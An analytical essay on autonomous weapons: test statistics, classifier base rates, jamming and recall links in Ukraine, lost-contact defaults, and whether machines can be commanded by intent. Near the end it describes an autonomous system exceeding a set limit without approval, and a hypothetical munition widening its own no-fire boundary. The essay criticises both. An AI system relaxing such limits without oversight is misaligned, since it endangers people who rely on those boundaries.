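A munition that completes 300 trials without a failure may still fail sometimes, because a weapon that rarely fails will often pass a short series of tests. If the trials are independent and the chance of failure in each is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5 per cent, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, or 1 per cent for 300 trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

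For 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. A munition that fails once in every hundred attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 300. An army that fired 2,000 such munitions in a war could expect about twenty failures, despite the clean test record. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 clean trials.

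This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Testers learn little more from 300 flights past the same parked tank on the same afternoon than from the first few. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the testers divide their 300 trials equally among ten kinds of terrain, they have only 30 for each, and the upper bound for each rises to about 10 per cent. If they hold all 300 in a desert, they have no figure for wet woodland.

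Conditions can also occur together. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, smoke, dusk or a low sun, have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take more than 300,000 trials. Many combinations are surely harmless, and engineers can judge which to test. But Holland Michel observes that some failures may arise only from a very specific set of circumstances that nobody could have foreseen. Simulation can provide many trials at low cost, but a simulated trial in fog shows only how the weapon performs in the simulator's model of fog.

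The average failure rate is even less informative against an intelligent enemy. If a munition fails in 1 per cent of trials overall but in half of those with a certain kind of netting, the enemy will use that netting, and the failure rate in combat could be far higher than 1 per cent.

In UNIDIR's announcement of a later study, Holland Michel says that the ways in which autonomous systems fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", while Wood expects a reliable weapon's mistakes to be fairly predictable. Each is right about some errors. Anyone who knows that a weapon detects targets by the sound of heavy engines can predict that it might mistake a bulldozer for a target, even if it has never been tested on one. It is much harder to predict that a system will mistake radiators for people. Even then, experienced users know that some such failure is likely sooner or later, which raises a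 legal question about what they should have foreseen.

### How the place changes the result

A commander can't tell from a classifier's error rates alone how many of its identifications will be wrong, even if the testers have measured those rates accurately. She also needs to know what is in the area.

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of military targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. These figures are invented, but they suggest high accuracy. An army uses the classifier to look for tanks along a busy road with 1,000 civilian vehicles and 2 military ones, while a navy uses it in a stretch of sea that most merchant ships have left. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it performs equally well in both places.

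| | Busy road | Stretch of sea |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects | 1,000 vehicles | 10 ships |
| Military objects | 2 vehicles | 10 warships |
| False identifications (1% of civilian objects) | 10 | 0.1 |
| True identifications (95% of military objects) | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Share of identifications that are false | 84% | 1% |

On the road, more than four in five of the objects that the classifier flags as military are civilian. If a single munition met these vehicles in random order and attacked the first one it flagged, it would probably hit a civilian one. At sea, only about one in a hundred of the objects flagged by the same classifier would be civilian. With these error rates, half of the flagged objects are civilian wherever there are 95 civilian objects for each military one.

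A better classifier would help, but for only one in ten of its alarms on the road to be false, the makers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,700. By the 3/n rule, to claim the lower rate with 95 per cent confidence, they would need to test the classifier on about 14,000 civilian vehicles similar to those on the road, without a single false alarm.

Wood suggests combining sensors, such as a camera with radar, heat or sound. If a second sensor had the same error rates, and the munition attacked only when both identified a target, there would be about 0.1 false identifications on the road and 1.8 true ones. This would greatly reduce false identifications while losing few true ones, but only if the two sensors' errors were independent. A large excavator is hot, loud and made of steel, so both sensors could easily mistake it for a target.

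In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) compares two existing weapons that act by themselves and cannot tell a lawful target from a civilian: the anti-personnel landmine and the Phalanx gun. He points out that most people condemn the mine, while the Phalanx has caused no comparable concern, and he attributes this to where the weapons operate. Anyone may step on a mine, but hardly anything except a missile approaches a warship fast and low over the sea. A Phalanx beside a busy airport would put civilians at much greater risk.

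How long a weapon stays active matters in much the same way as where it is used. A mine may remain in a field long after the soldiers have left and the farmers have returned. Blanchard and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, list long range and long duration among the features that make an autonomous weapon more hazardous, because the people who control it know less about what is happening around it.

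Predictability also depends on the kind of war. Wood argues that when regular armies fight each other with tanks and aircraft, telling lawful targets from civilian objects is often a fairly simple matter of recognizing objects. That is much less true where fighters wear no uniforms and drive the same pickup trucks as civilians. A classifier could then recognize every truck correctly without helping to decide which ones to attack.

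### Comparison with shells and soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders have always relied on unpredictable means. Shells scatter and soldiers make mistakes, yet few people conclude that armies must do without them. Corn goes further and says that soldiers are autonomous weapons, because they have to use their own judgement in battle and no training or supervision can guarantee that they will always use it lawfully.

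The comparison with shells is fair for error rates, because testers can measure how often a classifier errs under given conditions, much as they can measure the scatter of shells. But most stray shells land fairly near the aim point, whereas a munition can misidentify a target anywhere it searches. If it searches ten square kilometres, every vehicle in that area is at some risk. A commander can reduce this difference by shrinking the search area, but the munition will then miss tanks that have moved out of it.

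Soldiers' error rates are harder to measure than those of machines, because no army could put a soldier through 3,000 independent trials before sending him to war. Corn thinks it is almost impossible to assess fully the risk that a person's judgement will fail, because the weakness may stay hidden until it is too late. He cites Robert Bales, a US Army staff sergeant who carried out a massacre in Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2012.

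When an army uses many copies of an autonomous weapon, large failures can be more likely than with soldiers, because the copies can share a fault. Suppose that each of a hundred soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake on a given day, and that their mistakes are independent. On average there will be one mistake a day, and the chance of five or more is well under 1 per cent. Now suppose that a hundred munitions share a fault that appears only in certain light, which occurs on one day in a hundred. The average is still one mistake a day, but all hundred mistakes happen on the same day. A battlegroup can recover from one wrongly aimed attack, but a hundred in an afternoon could destroy a friendly company or a village.

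Real cases lie between these extremes. Soldiers share training, rumours and bad intelligence, as the bombing of the hospital at Kunduz showed, and the sensors on a hundred munitions in different places will not all detect the same thing. Still, a hundred soldiers who come across an odd-looking object are unlikely to misread it in the same way, and the first to recognise it can tell the others. Identical munitions have the advantage that engineers can install a correction in all the remaining ones much faster than an army can retrain its soldiers. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and a munition that explodes on its target destroys much of the evidence.

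Officers are also more familiar with how people fail. They know that exhausted or frightened soldiers make bad decisions and that soldiers who have just lost a friend may want revenge. A good company commander looks for these signs and can rest a platoon or put a steadier sergeant in charge. A munition has the advantage of never being tired or vengeful, but it may give no outward sign that it is about to mistake a row of radiators for a line of infantry.

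The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus also considers autonomous weapons problematic at present because they lack predictability. He surveys three ethical arguments against these weapons, but finds that some of them fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

Wood proposes comparing an autonomous weapon with whatever else is available for the same task. He says it may be the most discriminating weapon a commander has for destroying armour in a particular area. This is a good argument when the alternative is to shell the whole wood. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability should limit how, when and where armies use these weapons, but does not justify a blanket conclusion about them. Both arguments depend on the commander being able to compare the likely harm from two weapons. She knows roughly how artillery will behave in a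 wood like this one, but she can only guess how the autonomous munition will behave unless she has its error rates from similar places.

### How commanders come to trust what they send

Corn starts by asking why anyone trusts soldiers. Initial training teaches recruits to obey, even when an order to hold fire goes against their instincts. Their unit commanders then train them further and try to build a culture that values restraint as well as aggression. Where they can, senior officers also avoid giving a unit a mission it has not prepared for, such as peacekeeping for troops who have trained only for high-intensity combat. By the time a commander sends a platoon into a village, she may have spent months watching the soldiers and influencing how they use their judgement.

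A commander can do none of this with an autonomous weapon. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier who goes into battle straight from initial training, without having trained with the unit. He says even this comparison is too generous, because a new soldier begins to absorb the habits of the unit and its leaders on arrival. The commander therefore has to take the weapon's judgement "on faith".

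Corn argues that this faith is reasonable only if other people have justified it before the commander receives the weapon. He wants the armed forces to define the weapon's task and purpose precisely, including any limits on its use. A weapon meant to suppress air defences in open country would then have to pass different tests from one meant to fight infantry in a town. He also wants national standards for legal compliance and a rigorous legal review, with no exceptions for weapons that fall short. He thinks the standard should be higher than for a new soldier, because the commander will have almost no chance to correct the weapon's judgement later and because experts can examine software objectively and "debug" it to a degree that is impossible with people.

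That second reason is less convincing now. A programmer who finds that a conventional program miscalculates the range can usually trace the error to particular lines of code and correct them. When a neural network mistakes radiators for people, there may be no such lines. Engineers can add pictures of radiators to the training data, retrain the network and test it again, but they can't be sure that the new version won't make equally strange errors. The commander's lack of influence is still reason enough for Corn's higher standard, but verifying that a weapon meets it will be harder than he expected.

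Corn may also underestimate what the commander can contribute. He believes the development phase will be decisive in whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law, and that decisions in the field will have much less influence. Yet the mine and the Phalanx differ mainly in where people use them, and the commander decides where to use a munition like the one at the river. She can't change how it selects targets, but she can learn how it tends to behave, as gunners do with a particular gun. Her battlegroup could fly practice versions over its own tanks, lorries and diggers, in local weather, and record what the classifier picks out. A few dozen flights would prove little about rare failures, but they could quickly expose common ones that the makers' tests had missed.

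Before launching at the river, the commander would want to know which software version the testers used, in what terrain and weather, and how often it wrongly flagged civilian vehicles. She would also want a recent report on the road. If the road is empty and the munition will search the wood for the next five minutes, a good test record might justify the launch. Delaying the search until one o'clock would not change the test record, but the report on the road would be an hour old by then.

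## Flexibility: changing or stopping an attack after launch

The munition at the river has no radio link, so the commander can't act on anything she learns after launching it. Suppose it had one. She launches at noon as before, and at 12:52 the civilian cars stop beside the wood. The munition won't start searching until 1:00, so she has eight minutes to call it off.

### What a recall requires

For a change of orders to work, four things have to happen:

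1. The commander learns that something has changed.
2. The new order reaches the weapon.
3. The weapon is able to carry it out.
4. The commander hears that it has done so.

At the river, a brigade surveillance drone films the cars as they stop. An analyst notices them at 12:54 and checks that they are civilian. Brigade calls the battlegroup at 12:57, and the munition's operator sends the order to cancel at 12:58. The radio signal takes a fraction of a second, so people account for nearly all of the six minutes. If the analyst had spent three more minutes looking at another road, the munition would have begun its search before anyone sent the order.

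The most recent view of a target often comes from the weapon's own camera. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry explosives, steer by video from the nose. If jamming cuts both the video and the command link, they can't see the target or steer. Even when the video works, it arrives late. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by a Washington think tank, reports signal delays of two to three seconds. In three seconds, a lorry at 60 km/h travels 50 metres. If somebody steps out from behind it, the pilot sees this late and then needs time to decide what to do.

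The order may also fail to reach the weapon. Jammers broadcast powerful noise on the frequencies that the link uses. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and much larger ones that disrupt whole areas. At 100 km/h a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so even a small jammer can cut off the pilot's control in the final seconds of flight, when the target is easiest to see. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

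A weapon's own maneuvers can break its communication link. The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives and sharp turns can make its antenna lose the satellites, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026), which relays an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. The pilot may therefore lose contact because the attack has begun, even without jamming.

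If the order does arrive, the weapon must be able to carry it out. The VGI-9, a targeting system that Ukrainians fit to FPV drones, locks onto a point that the pilot selects and then flies there by itself. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to hit the thinnest armour on a tank, but this is much less control than being able to send the drone elsewhere. Redirecting a weapon is generally harder than cancelling its attack, because the new target must be within the range left in the battery and of a kind that the software can recognize. Someone must also estimate the civilian harm again for the new location.

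An enemy who learns to imitate the stop command could cancel a whole salvo with one false message. The weapon's makers therefore have to build in a check that each message is genuine, and it must work quickly over a poor link.

Finally, the commander needs confirmation that the munition received the order. The reply travels through the same jamming as the order, so silence may mean that the order never arrived or that the reply was lost. Computer scientists call a version of this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The commander would also get no reply if the munition had already exploded on its target. If she wants to send infantry into the wood, she has to assume that the munition is still searching until she can be sure its battery has run out.

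If each of the four steps works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the order stops the attack 73 per cent of the time, and 66 per cent of the time the commander also knows that it worked. In practice, a single jammer may block the surveillance video, the order and the reply together, so a second radio on the same frequencies would help less than it appears to.

### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

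Ukrainian forces have increasingly dealt with jamming by letting the drone finish the flight on its own, which they call last-mile navigation. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target and confirms it. A small onboard computer then tracks the target and steers, so the drone keeps going if the link fails in the last few hundred metres.

In mid-2025 neither side was yet using such drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said its performance was mediocre on the drones used near the front. Both armies had turned to drones that unwind a long optical fibre behind them and so need no radio. By July 2026, however, the newsletter Trench Art was describing widespread adoption, first in short-range FPV drones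 from 2025 and then in larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), written for a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that pilots still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch, and adds that full autonomy is hardly desirable from a military point of view.

The best evidence that drones complete attacks without a link comes from people who don't sell them. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the callsign Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said that without the additional guidance "we simply could not hit it". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video, taken from a Russian intercept of a Ukrainian drone's feed, in which the drone continues towards its locked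 target after the signal fails. Zhluktenko said that operators frequently lose the signal shortly before impact and that many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock for this reason. He serves in the army that uses these drones, so he isn't neutral, but he has no obvious reason to invent the loss of signal.

Footage also shows a failure in January 2024, when a Russian Lancet loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Nobody could have corrected such a fault in the final second, even with a link to the munition. A similar error near a house could kill the people inside.

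How well the guidance works on average is much less certain. CSIS gives a success rate of around 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it, based on interviews with soldiers and companies rather than a controlled comparison. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although the ranges imply anything from three and a half to eight times. Pilots may also use drones with guidance on easier or more valuable targets and in better weather, which could skew the comparison. A large improvement is plausible, because a drone that would otherwise have crashed when jammed now has a chance of reaching its target, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

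Manufacturers' claims deserve more caution. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module detects and locks onto targets from a kilometre away and can then operate by itself for up to three kilometres. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that FPV cameras could not recognize targets even at 500 metres. The two may have meant different cameras or targets. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

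The evidence that drones choose their own targets after losing contact is even weaker. Ukraine says that some drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, lost their signal, followed their planned routes, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* (2026) attributes this account to Ukraine, which was describing its own famous success. A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist has reported that a Russian drone, launched 30 to 50 times a day in 2025, selects targets and strikes without an operator's approval. The Hornet is said to identify targets automatically, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that AI's precise role in it is very hard to establish. After more than a dozen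 interviews, Euromaidan Press concluded that no drone yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may be an exception, depending on how much its operators had chosen in advance.

These differences greatly affect a commander's control. A drone that locks on at one kilometre and flies at 100 km/h reaches its target 36 seconds later. During that time it is about as hard to stop as a shell, and a person has picked its target, as with a shell, whereas the munition at the river picks its own.

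Better guidance may reduce some of the danger to bystanders. CSIS reports that units with guidance systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A drone that has no guidance system and loses contact with its pilot comes down somewhere unintended, usually with its explosives on board, so using fewer drones means fewer of these accidents.

Optical fibre avoids the choice by preserving the pilot's control until impact. However, the drone has to carry a heavy spool, the length of the fibre limits its range, and the fibre may get cut. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026) adds that the windings can dampen the spread of fragments from the warhead. These drawbacks may well be acceptable for a drone attacking a vehicle ten kilometres away, but no fibre could reach a refinery more than a thousand kilometres inside Russia.

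### Limits on time and place

A commander who can't count on sending a new order after launch can decide beforehand where the original order applies and when it expires. A weapon that flies at 100 km/h and is free to search for half an hour could end up anywhere within 50 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres (π × 50²). If its orders confine it to a box measuring 5 kilometres by 5, it can attack only within 25 square kilometres, roughly one three-hundredth of that area. An officer can study a box of that size on a map and have a surveillance drone look at most of its roads, which would be impossible for the larger area in the time available.

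But the box doesn't keep civilians out. If it is empty when the commander last looks, and civilians enter at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that none has entered after t hours is e^(−t/2), where e is about 2.718.

| Time since the last look | Area within reach at 100 km/h without a box | Chance that no civilian has entered the box |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 220 km² | 96% |
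| 30 minutes | 7,850 km² | 78% |
| 1 hour | 31,400 km² | 61% |
| 2 hours | 125,700 km² | 37% |

To be 95 per cent sure that the box is still empty, the commander would have to finish the attack within about six minutes of her last look. The time runs from that look, not from the launch. If the surveillance report is already 20 minutes old when she launches, and the weapon then searches for ten minutes, she should read the row for half an hour.

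Civilians seldom move at random. They go to market in the morning, and they flee in groups when shelling starts. A commander who knows the district can sometimes choose a quiet hour, when civilians are less likely to enter the area than the table indicates. But an attack may itself change who is on the road, and last week's average is a poor guide to the movements of people fleeing today. The calculation also does not establish that anyone who enters will be hurt, which depends on the weapon and on how close they come to a target.

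The time limit is easier to enforce than the area limit, because a clock inside the weapon keeps running whatever the enemy broadcasts. To stay inside a box, a weapon has to determine its position, and the jamming that cuts the command link often blocks satellite navigation too. Some drones instead compare the view below with stored satellite images, but according to Euromaidan Press, a system trained in too few weather conditions might be confused by snow on the ground. The VGI-9 also has a simpler mode for flying through jamming, which holds height, speed and direction constant. At 100 km/h, a drone in that mode would cross the whole box in three minutes and keep going. A weapon that can no longer reliably determine its position should therefore not be free to attack, even if it has time left.

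Such errors are more serious on long flights. A Ukrainian expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could threaten friendly forces or civilians if it made an error on the way. He saw this as a reason to keep an operator who at least guides the drone to the right area.

Deveraux proposes that staffs set these limits whenever they plan to use an autonomous weapon. His checklist covers the flight path, the engagement area and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The last item is useful because it limits how old the weapon's instructions can get without limiting the length of the mission. A munition could stay in the air for three hours if somebody renewed its permission to attack every ten minutes. If the link failed, the permission would expire without anyone having to send a message.

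Limits on time and place also affect the commander's own troops. She can keep them safe by ordering them to stay out of the box until the time limit expires, though civilians never hear the order and so can't obey it. But the order also restricts what her troops can do. At the river, the infantry saw a chance to capture the two tanks and took it, as mission command encourages. If the box had been in force, they would have had to leave the tanks alone, and the crews might have come back. The enemy can also leave the box before the time limit expires. A tank in the middle of it, moving at 30 km/h, can drive out in five minutes.

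### What the weapon does when it loses contact

Someone has to decide in advance what the weapon will do if the link fails, and each option protects some people while putting others at greater risk. The engineers who write the software may make this choice for every mission, or they may let the commander choose a setting before launch.

| Default on losing contact | Effect on the mission | Risk to civilians | Risk to friendly troops |
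|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to a target that a person has chosen | Can still succeed | People who arrive in the last seconds | Troops who have just reached the target |
| Carry on searching | Can still succeed | Grows with time and area | Grows in the same way, unless they stay out of the area |
| Hold: circle without attacking | Delayed, and lost if the battery runs out | Low at first, but the weapon must come down somewhere | They may have to wait before they can advance |
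| Return | Abandoned, though the weapon may be reusable | Low if it can still navigate | An armed weapon flies towards them |
| Disarm and land or crash | Abandoned, and the enemy may recover the weapon | An unexploded warhead on the ground | The same warhead, if they advance later |
| Self-destruct | Abandoned, and the weapon is lost | Blast and fragments below | The same, if they are underneath |

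A drone that can fly 40 kilometres on one battery can attack a target 40 kilometres away if it doesn't have to return, but only 20 kilometres away if it must keep enough charge to come home. To return, it also has to find its way through jamming, and the soldiers near the launch site have to recognize it as their own and not shoot it down.

Makers of reconnaissance drones treat the loss of satellite navigation differently from makers of attack drones, because a lost reconnaissance drone does less harm. KrattWorks, a drone manufacturer, told IEEE Spectrum for *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* that a drone without satellite navigation can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it regains the signal. Either is reasonable for a reconnaissance drone, but a munition that flies on carries its warhead over whatever lies beyond the jamming.

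If drones stop their attack by default when they lose their link, the enemy can easily defend against them by jamming it. A tank crew with a portable jammer would be safe from every drone that worked this way. After a few attacks, the enemy would also know which frequencies to jam and how far away the drones break off.

Carrying on has the opposite fault, because defenders can no longer use jamming to protect a tank or a city. Ukrainian defenders block satellite navigation and radio control over Kyiv, but Russian Shahed attack drones with autonomous guidance continue to hit it. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, as saying that they now strike practically "at random". Attacks on 2 December 2026 killed at least nine people and injured 49. Beskrestnov speaks for one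 side in the war, and the casualty count doesn't separate drones by type of guidance or show where the attackers had aimed. But if he is right about the guidance, whoever sends such drones into a city of millions has accepted that nobody will be able to stop or correct them.

As Deveraux reads the US directive, a weapon that can't complete its mission within its limits needs new guidance from an operator to change the mission. If it can't get that guidance, it must self-destruct or return to base. He calls this an extra burden for units that depend on such weapons where communications are poor.

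Using one default for lost contact throughout the flight is probably a mistake. If a drone loses contact before anyone has confirmed a target, it could circle for a few minutes in case the link returns, then go home or disarm. Once a pilot has chosen a tank and the drone is ten seconds away, carrying on makes much more sense, because the pilot's information is fresh and a disarmed drone may still fall among the people it was meant to spare. An engineer could set the default to change at 30 seconds or two minutes from the target, and a commander could reasonably want a different figure for a village than for a forest.

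### Whether to require a link

Horowitz told Schneider that last-mile autonomy becomes "an absolute necessity" for armies that fight under heavy jamming. If the law or a commander's orders required a working link until impact, the weapons would be least useful under heavy jamming, where soldiers most want them. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (2026), Horowitz counts greater autonomy against jamming among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains, alongside longer-range weapons and success in the Black Sea. It is unclear how much of the change autonomy explains, but an army short of soldiers has strong reasons to want drones that can reach their targets despite jamming.

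In his 2025 book *War Without Oversight*, Paddy Walker takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that weapons without any supervision are neither practical nor feasible for military use, because no single set of rules can prepare them for the uncertainty of war, and he wants people to be able to intervene in time. Reviewing the book for the *Australian Army Journal*, Callum Hamilton and Benjamin Wood object that he doesn't explain how armies would put this into practice. They add that he concentrates on machines that carry out the whole process of finding and attacking targets, while the near-term trend is towards narrow functions under human control.

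Experience in Ukraine supports Horowitz's argument about the last kilometre of an attack. Requiring a link until impact would let small jammers defeat most of these drones, and it would gain little, because a pilot who sees the picture two or three seconds late can't do much in the last ten seconds. But his argument doesn't justify letting a drone search freely for an hour. Soldiers in Ukraine mostly say they need to be able to finish an attack on something a person has already seen, and a rule could preserve that ability while requiring a link until lock-on.

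Wide-area jamming is harder to deal with. CSIS describes a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres deep along the Russian border. Even at 200 km/h, a drone needs 18 minutes to cross it, and no pilot can count on reaching the drone during that time. An army must then choose between launching a weapon it can't recall and making no such attack. The weapon may be acceptable against a refinery or an ammunition depot. These targets stay in place, so planners can study them for weeks and choose an hour when few people are at work. One operator told CSIS that his missions come with a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and sets out the flight minute by minute. The weapon may also be acceptable against a radar site in open country or a warship far from shipping lanes.

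Armies badly want to stop enemy supply lorries far behind the front, where jamming and distance make the link to a weapon unreliable. The same roads carry buses and farm traffic, and the surveillance report may be an hour old by the time the weapon arrives. Some designers hope the weapon itself will detect any change in the traffic and call off the attack, but this is much harder for software than recognizing a lorry. Until software can do this reliably, confining weapons that can't be recalled to narrow tasks would let many lorries through, carrying ammunition to be used against the soldiers at the front.

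A commander can sometimes move the link to another route or frequency instead of giving it up. A second drone relaying the signal from high up can restore contact beyond a hill, and a spare frequency may give the operator a last look at the road before the weapon starts to search. CSIS warns that relays are not always available or reliable. If the relay fails before that last look, the weapon should have no permission to attack. But if it fails five seconds after the operator has picked out a military lorry with nobody near it, there is little to gain from calling the weapon back.

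## Whether a machine can be commanded by intent

A weapon that loses its communications link can act only on the orders it carried at launch, so the commander has to decide beforehand how much those orders leave to the software. She can give fixed instructions, or she can state her goal and let the software work out how to achieve it, which is roughly how mission command works with people. Some military researchers now want armies to command machines by intent too.

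### One task in two forms

Suppose the commander at the river wants time for her infantry to dig in. She could give the munition fixed instructions, such as "Attack any tank of this model inside this box between 1:00 and 1:20." Or she could give it her intent, such as "Keep the tanks in the wood from crossing the river before dark, so that the infantry can dig in, and don't harm civilians."

| What happens after launch | Munition with fixed instructions | Munition with the commander's intent |
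|---|---|---|
| Her infantry capture two tanks | Attacks them | Should leave them alone, if it can detect who holds them |
| Civilian cars stop beside the wood | Attacks anyway | Should wait, or attack a tank farther from the cars |
| The tanks move 200 metres outside the box | Finds nothing before its time runs out | Might follow them |
| The enemy brings up a bridging vehicle | Ignores it | Might attack it, because the tanks can't cross without it |
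| The tanks start to withdraw | Attacks any still in the box | Should let them go, but might treat the move as a new attack |

A staff officer could fill in the middle column before launch with some confidence. The right-hand column is full of "should" and "might" because its entries depend on how the software weighs one part of the order against another. If the software can take any of five actions at each of four moments, there are also 5⁴, or 625, possible sequences of actions, far more than the staff could rehearse.

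Fixed instructions make the munition technically predictable, but the commander still doesn't know who will be standing on the tank it attacks. She may not know which path a good platoon commander will take through the wood, but she can be fairly sure that he won't shoot her own infantry. She mainly needs to foresee the result, which a subordinate who adapts can make more predictable even though his movements are less so. The case for commanding machines by intent depends on whether software can do the same. If it can't, she gives up predictable behaviour without getting a more predictable result.

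### How much control is meaningful

Anyone who wants to leave more to the weapon has to deal with the standard of meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. Moyes wanted human control over individual attacks, but in Wood's view Article 36 gave only a passing account of what that would require. Others have since filled it in. Drawing on two earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that existing definitions have in common:

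1. Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon and its surroundings.
2. They can step in to change or stop what it does, with enough time to understand the situation first.
3. Designers have tested the weapon extensively, and it behaves predictably and reliably.
4. A framework of accountability covers the weapon from design to disposal.

The munition at the river could meet the requirements for training, testing and accountability, but nobody can intervene after launch. Wood calls definitions that require live oversight "bans in disguise", since a weapon that works without supervision could never meet them. He is right about the effect, but Moyes openly presented the standard as the centre of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

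The UN's expert group on these weapons has since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks that some states probably found the older phrase too politicized, and that the idea behind it survives. The newer phrase is easier to agree on, partly because it doesn't specify who decides what the context requires.

Wood himself believes that a person can control a weapon meaningfully without watching it. He argues that the weapon extends a commander's will if she limits where and when it operates, sets its targeting parameters and ties each deployment to a particular human decision. He compares it to a thermostat that adjusts the heating by itself after he sets it in the morning. In a more elaborate version, the thermostat estimates how warm he feels. One day it cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition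 may fall ill. Wood argues that the thermostat was under his control all along, even if he could change it only early in the morning, and that he was the one who forgot about the colleague.

Wood uses the example against the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a system under meaningful control must respond to the relevant moral reasons. The thermostat didn't respond to the colleague's illness, but Wood sees no loss of control in that.

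The example explains blame well but is less convincing about control, because by the afternoon Wood could regret the setting but no longer change it. The same problem weakens Deveraux's claim that humans always control these weapons. The example also fits fixed instructions much better than intent. When the munition attacks a tank of the chosen model in the chosen box, it carries out the commander's choice. If it attacks a bridging vehicle that she never thought about, it carries out her purpose, but the software chose the means. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which the person offloads it, and an order that states only a purpose moves a weapon some way towards the second kind.

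### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues accept that move and want doctrine to reflect it. They consider it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them so that an operator can supervise every step. Constant supervision also slows the machine and gives the enemy a link to jam. Under what they call meaningful human command, the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out the rest. It could even delegate parts of its task to other machines. The commander keeps authority and responsibility. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme with a more modest version of this aim, to spare soldiers from spending most of their attention on operating robots.

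Hepworth and colleagues openly accept the loss of predictability. They would have designers build in constraints and preferences that match the legal, ethical and military ones a commander works under, rather than try to forecast each of the machine's actions, which they say may be impossible.

An invented story about an unarmed vehicle illustrates the idea. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy air defences prevent evacuation by air. The commander puts him on a driverless ground vehicle and gives it an order in ordinary speech. Its software offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered track that debris may block, and a well-hidden route so steep that it may exhaust the vehicle's energy. The commander chooses the partly covered track and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander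 and recommend what to do.

The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 or 3 per cent. Then it meets a fallen tree, and going round would add 7 per cent. It reports this, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Few officers would object. On a 40-minute journey, the difference between 5 and 7 per cent is 48 seconds, and waiting at the tree with a dying man would have been absurd. But suppose the munition at the river had the same latitude. The tanks leave the box, the link fails, and the software extends the box by 300 metres to serve the larger purpose. The commander had told her infantry that they would be safe in that extra area. The 5 per cent limit determined when the vehicle had to consult, but other people's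 lives depend on the edge of the box. Even a human subordinate may not fire into a no-fire area merely because he thinks the commander would approve. Nothing in the story supports letting a weapon relax such a boundary, least of all when nobody can check what it is doing.

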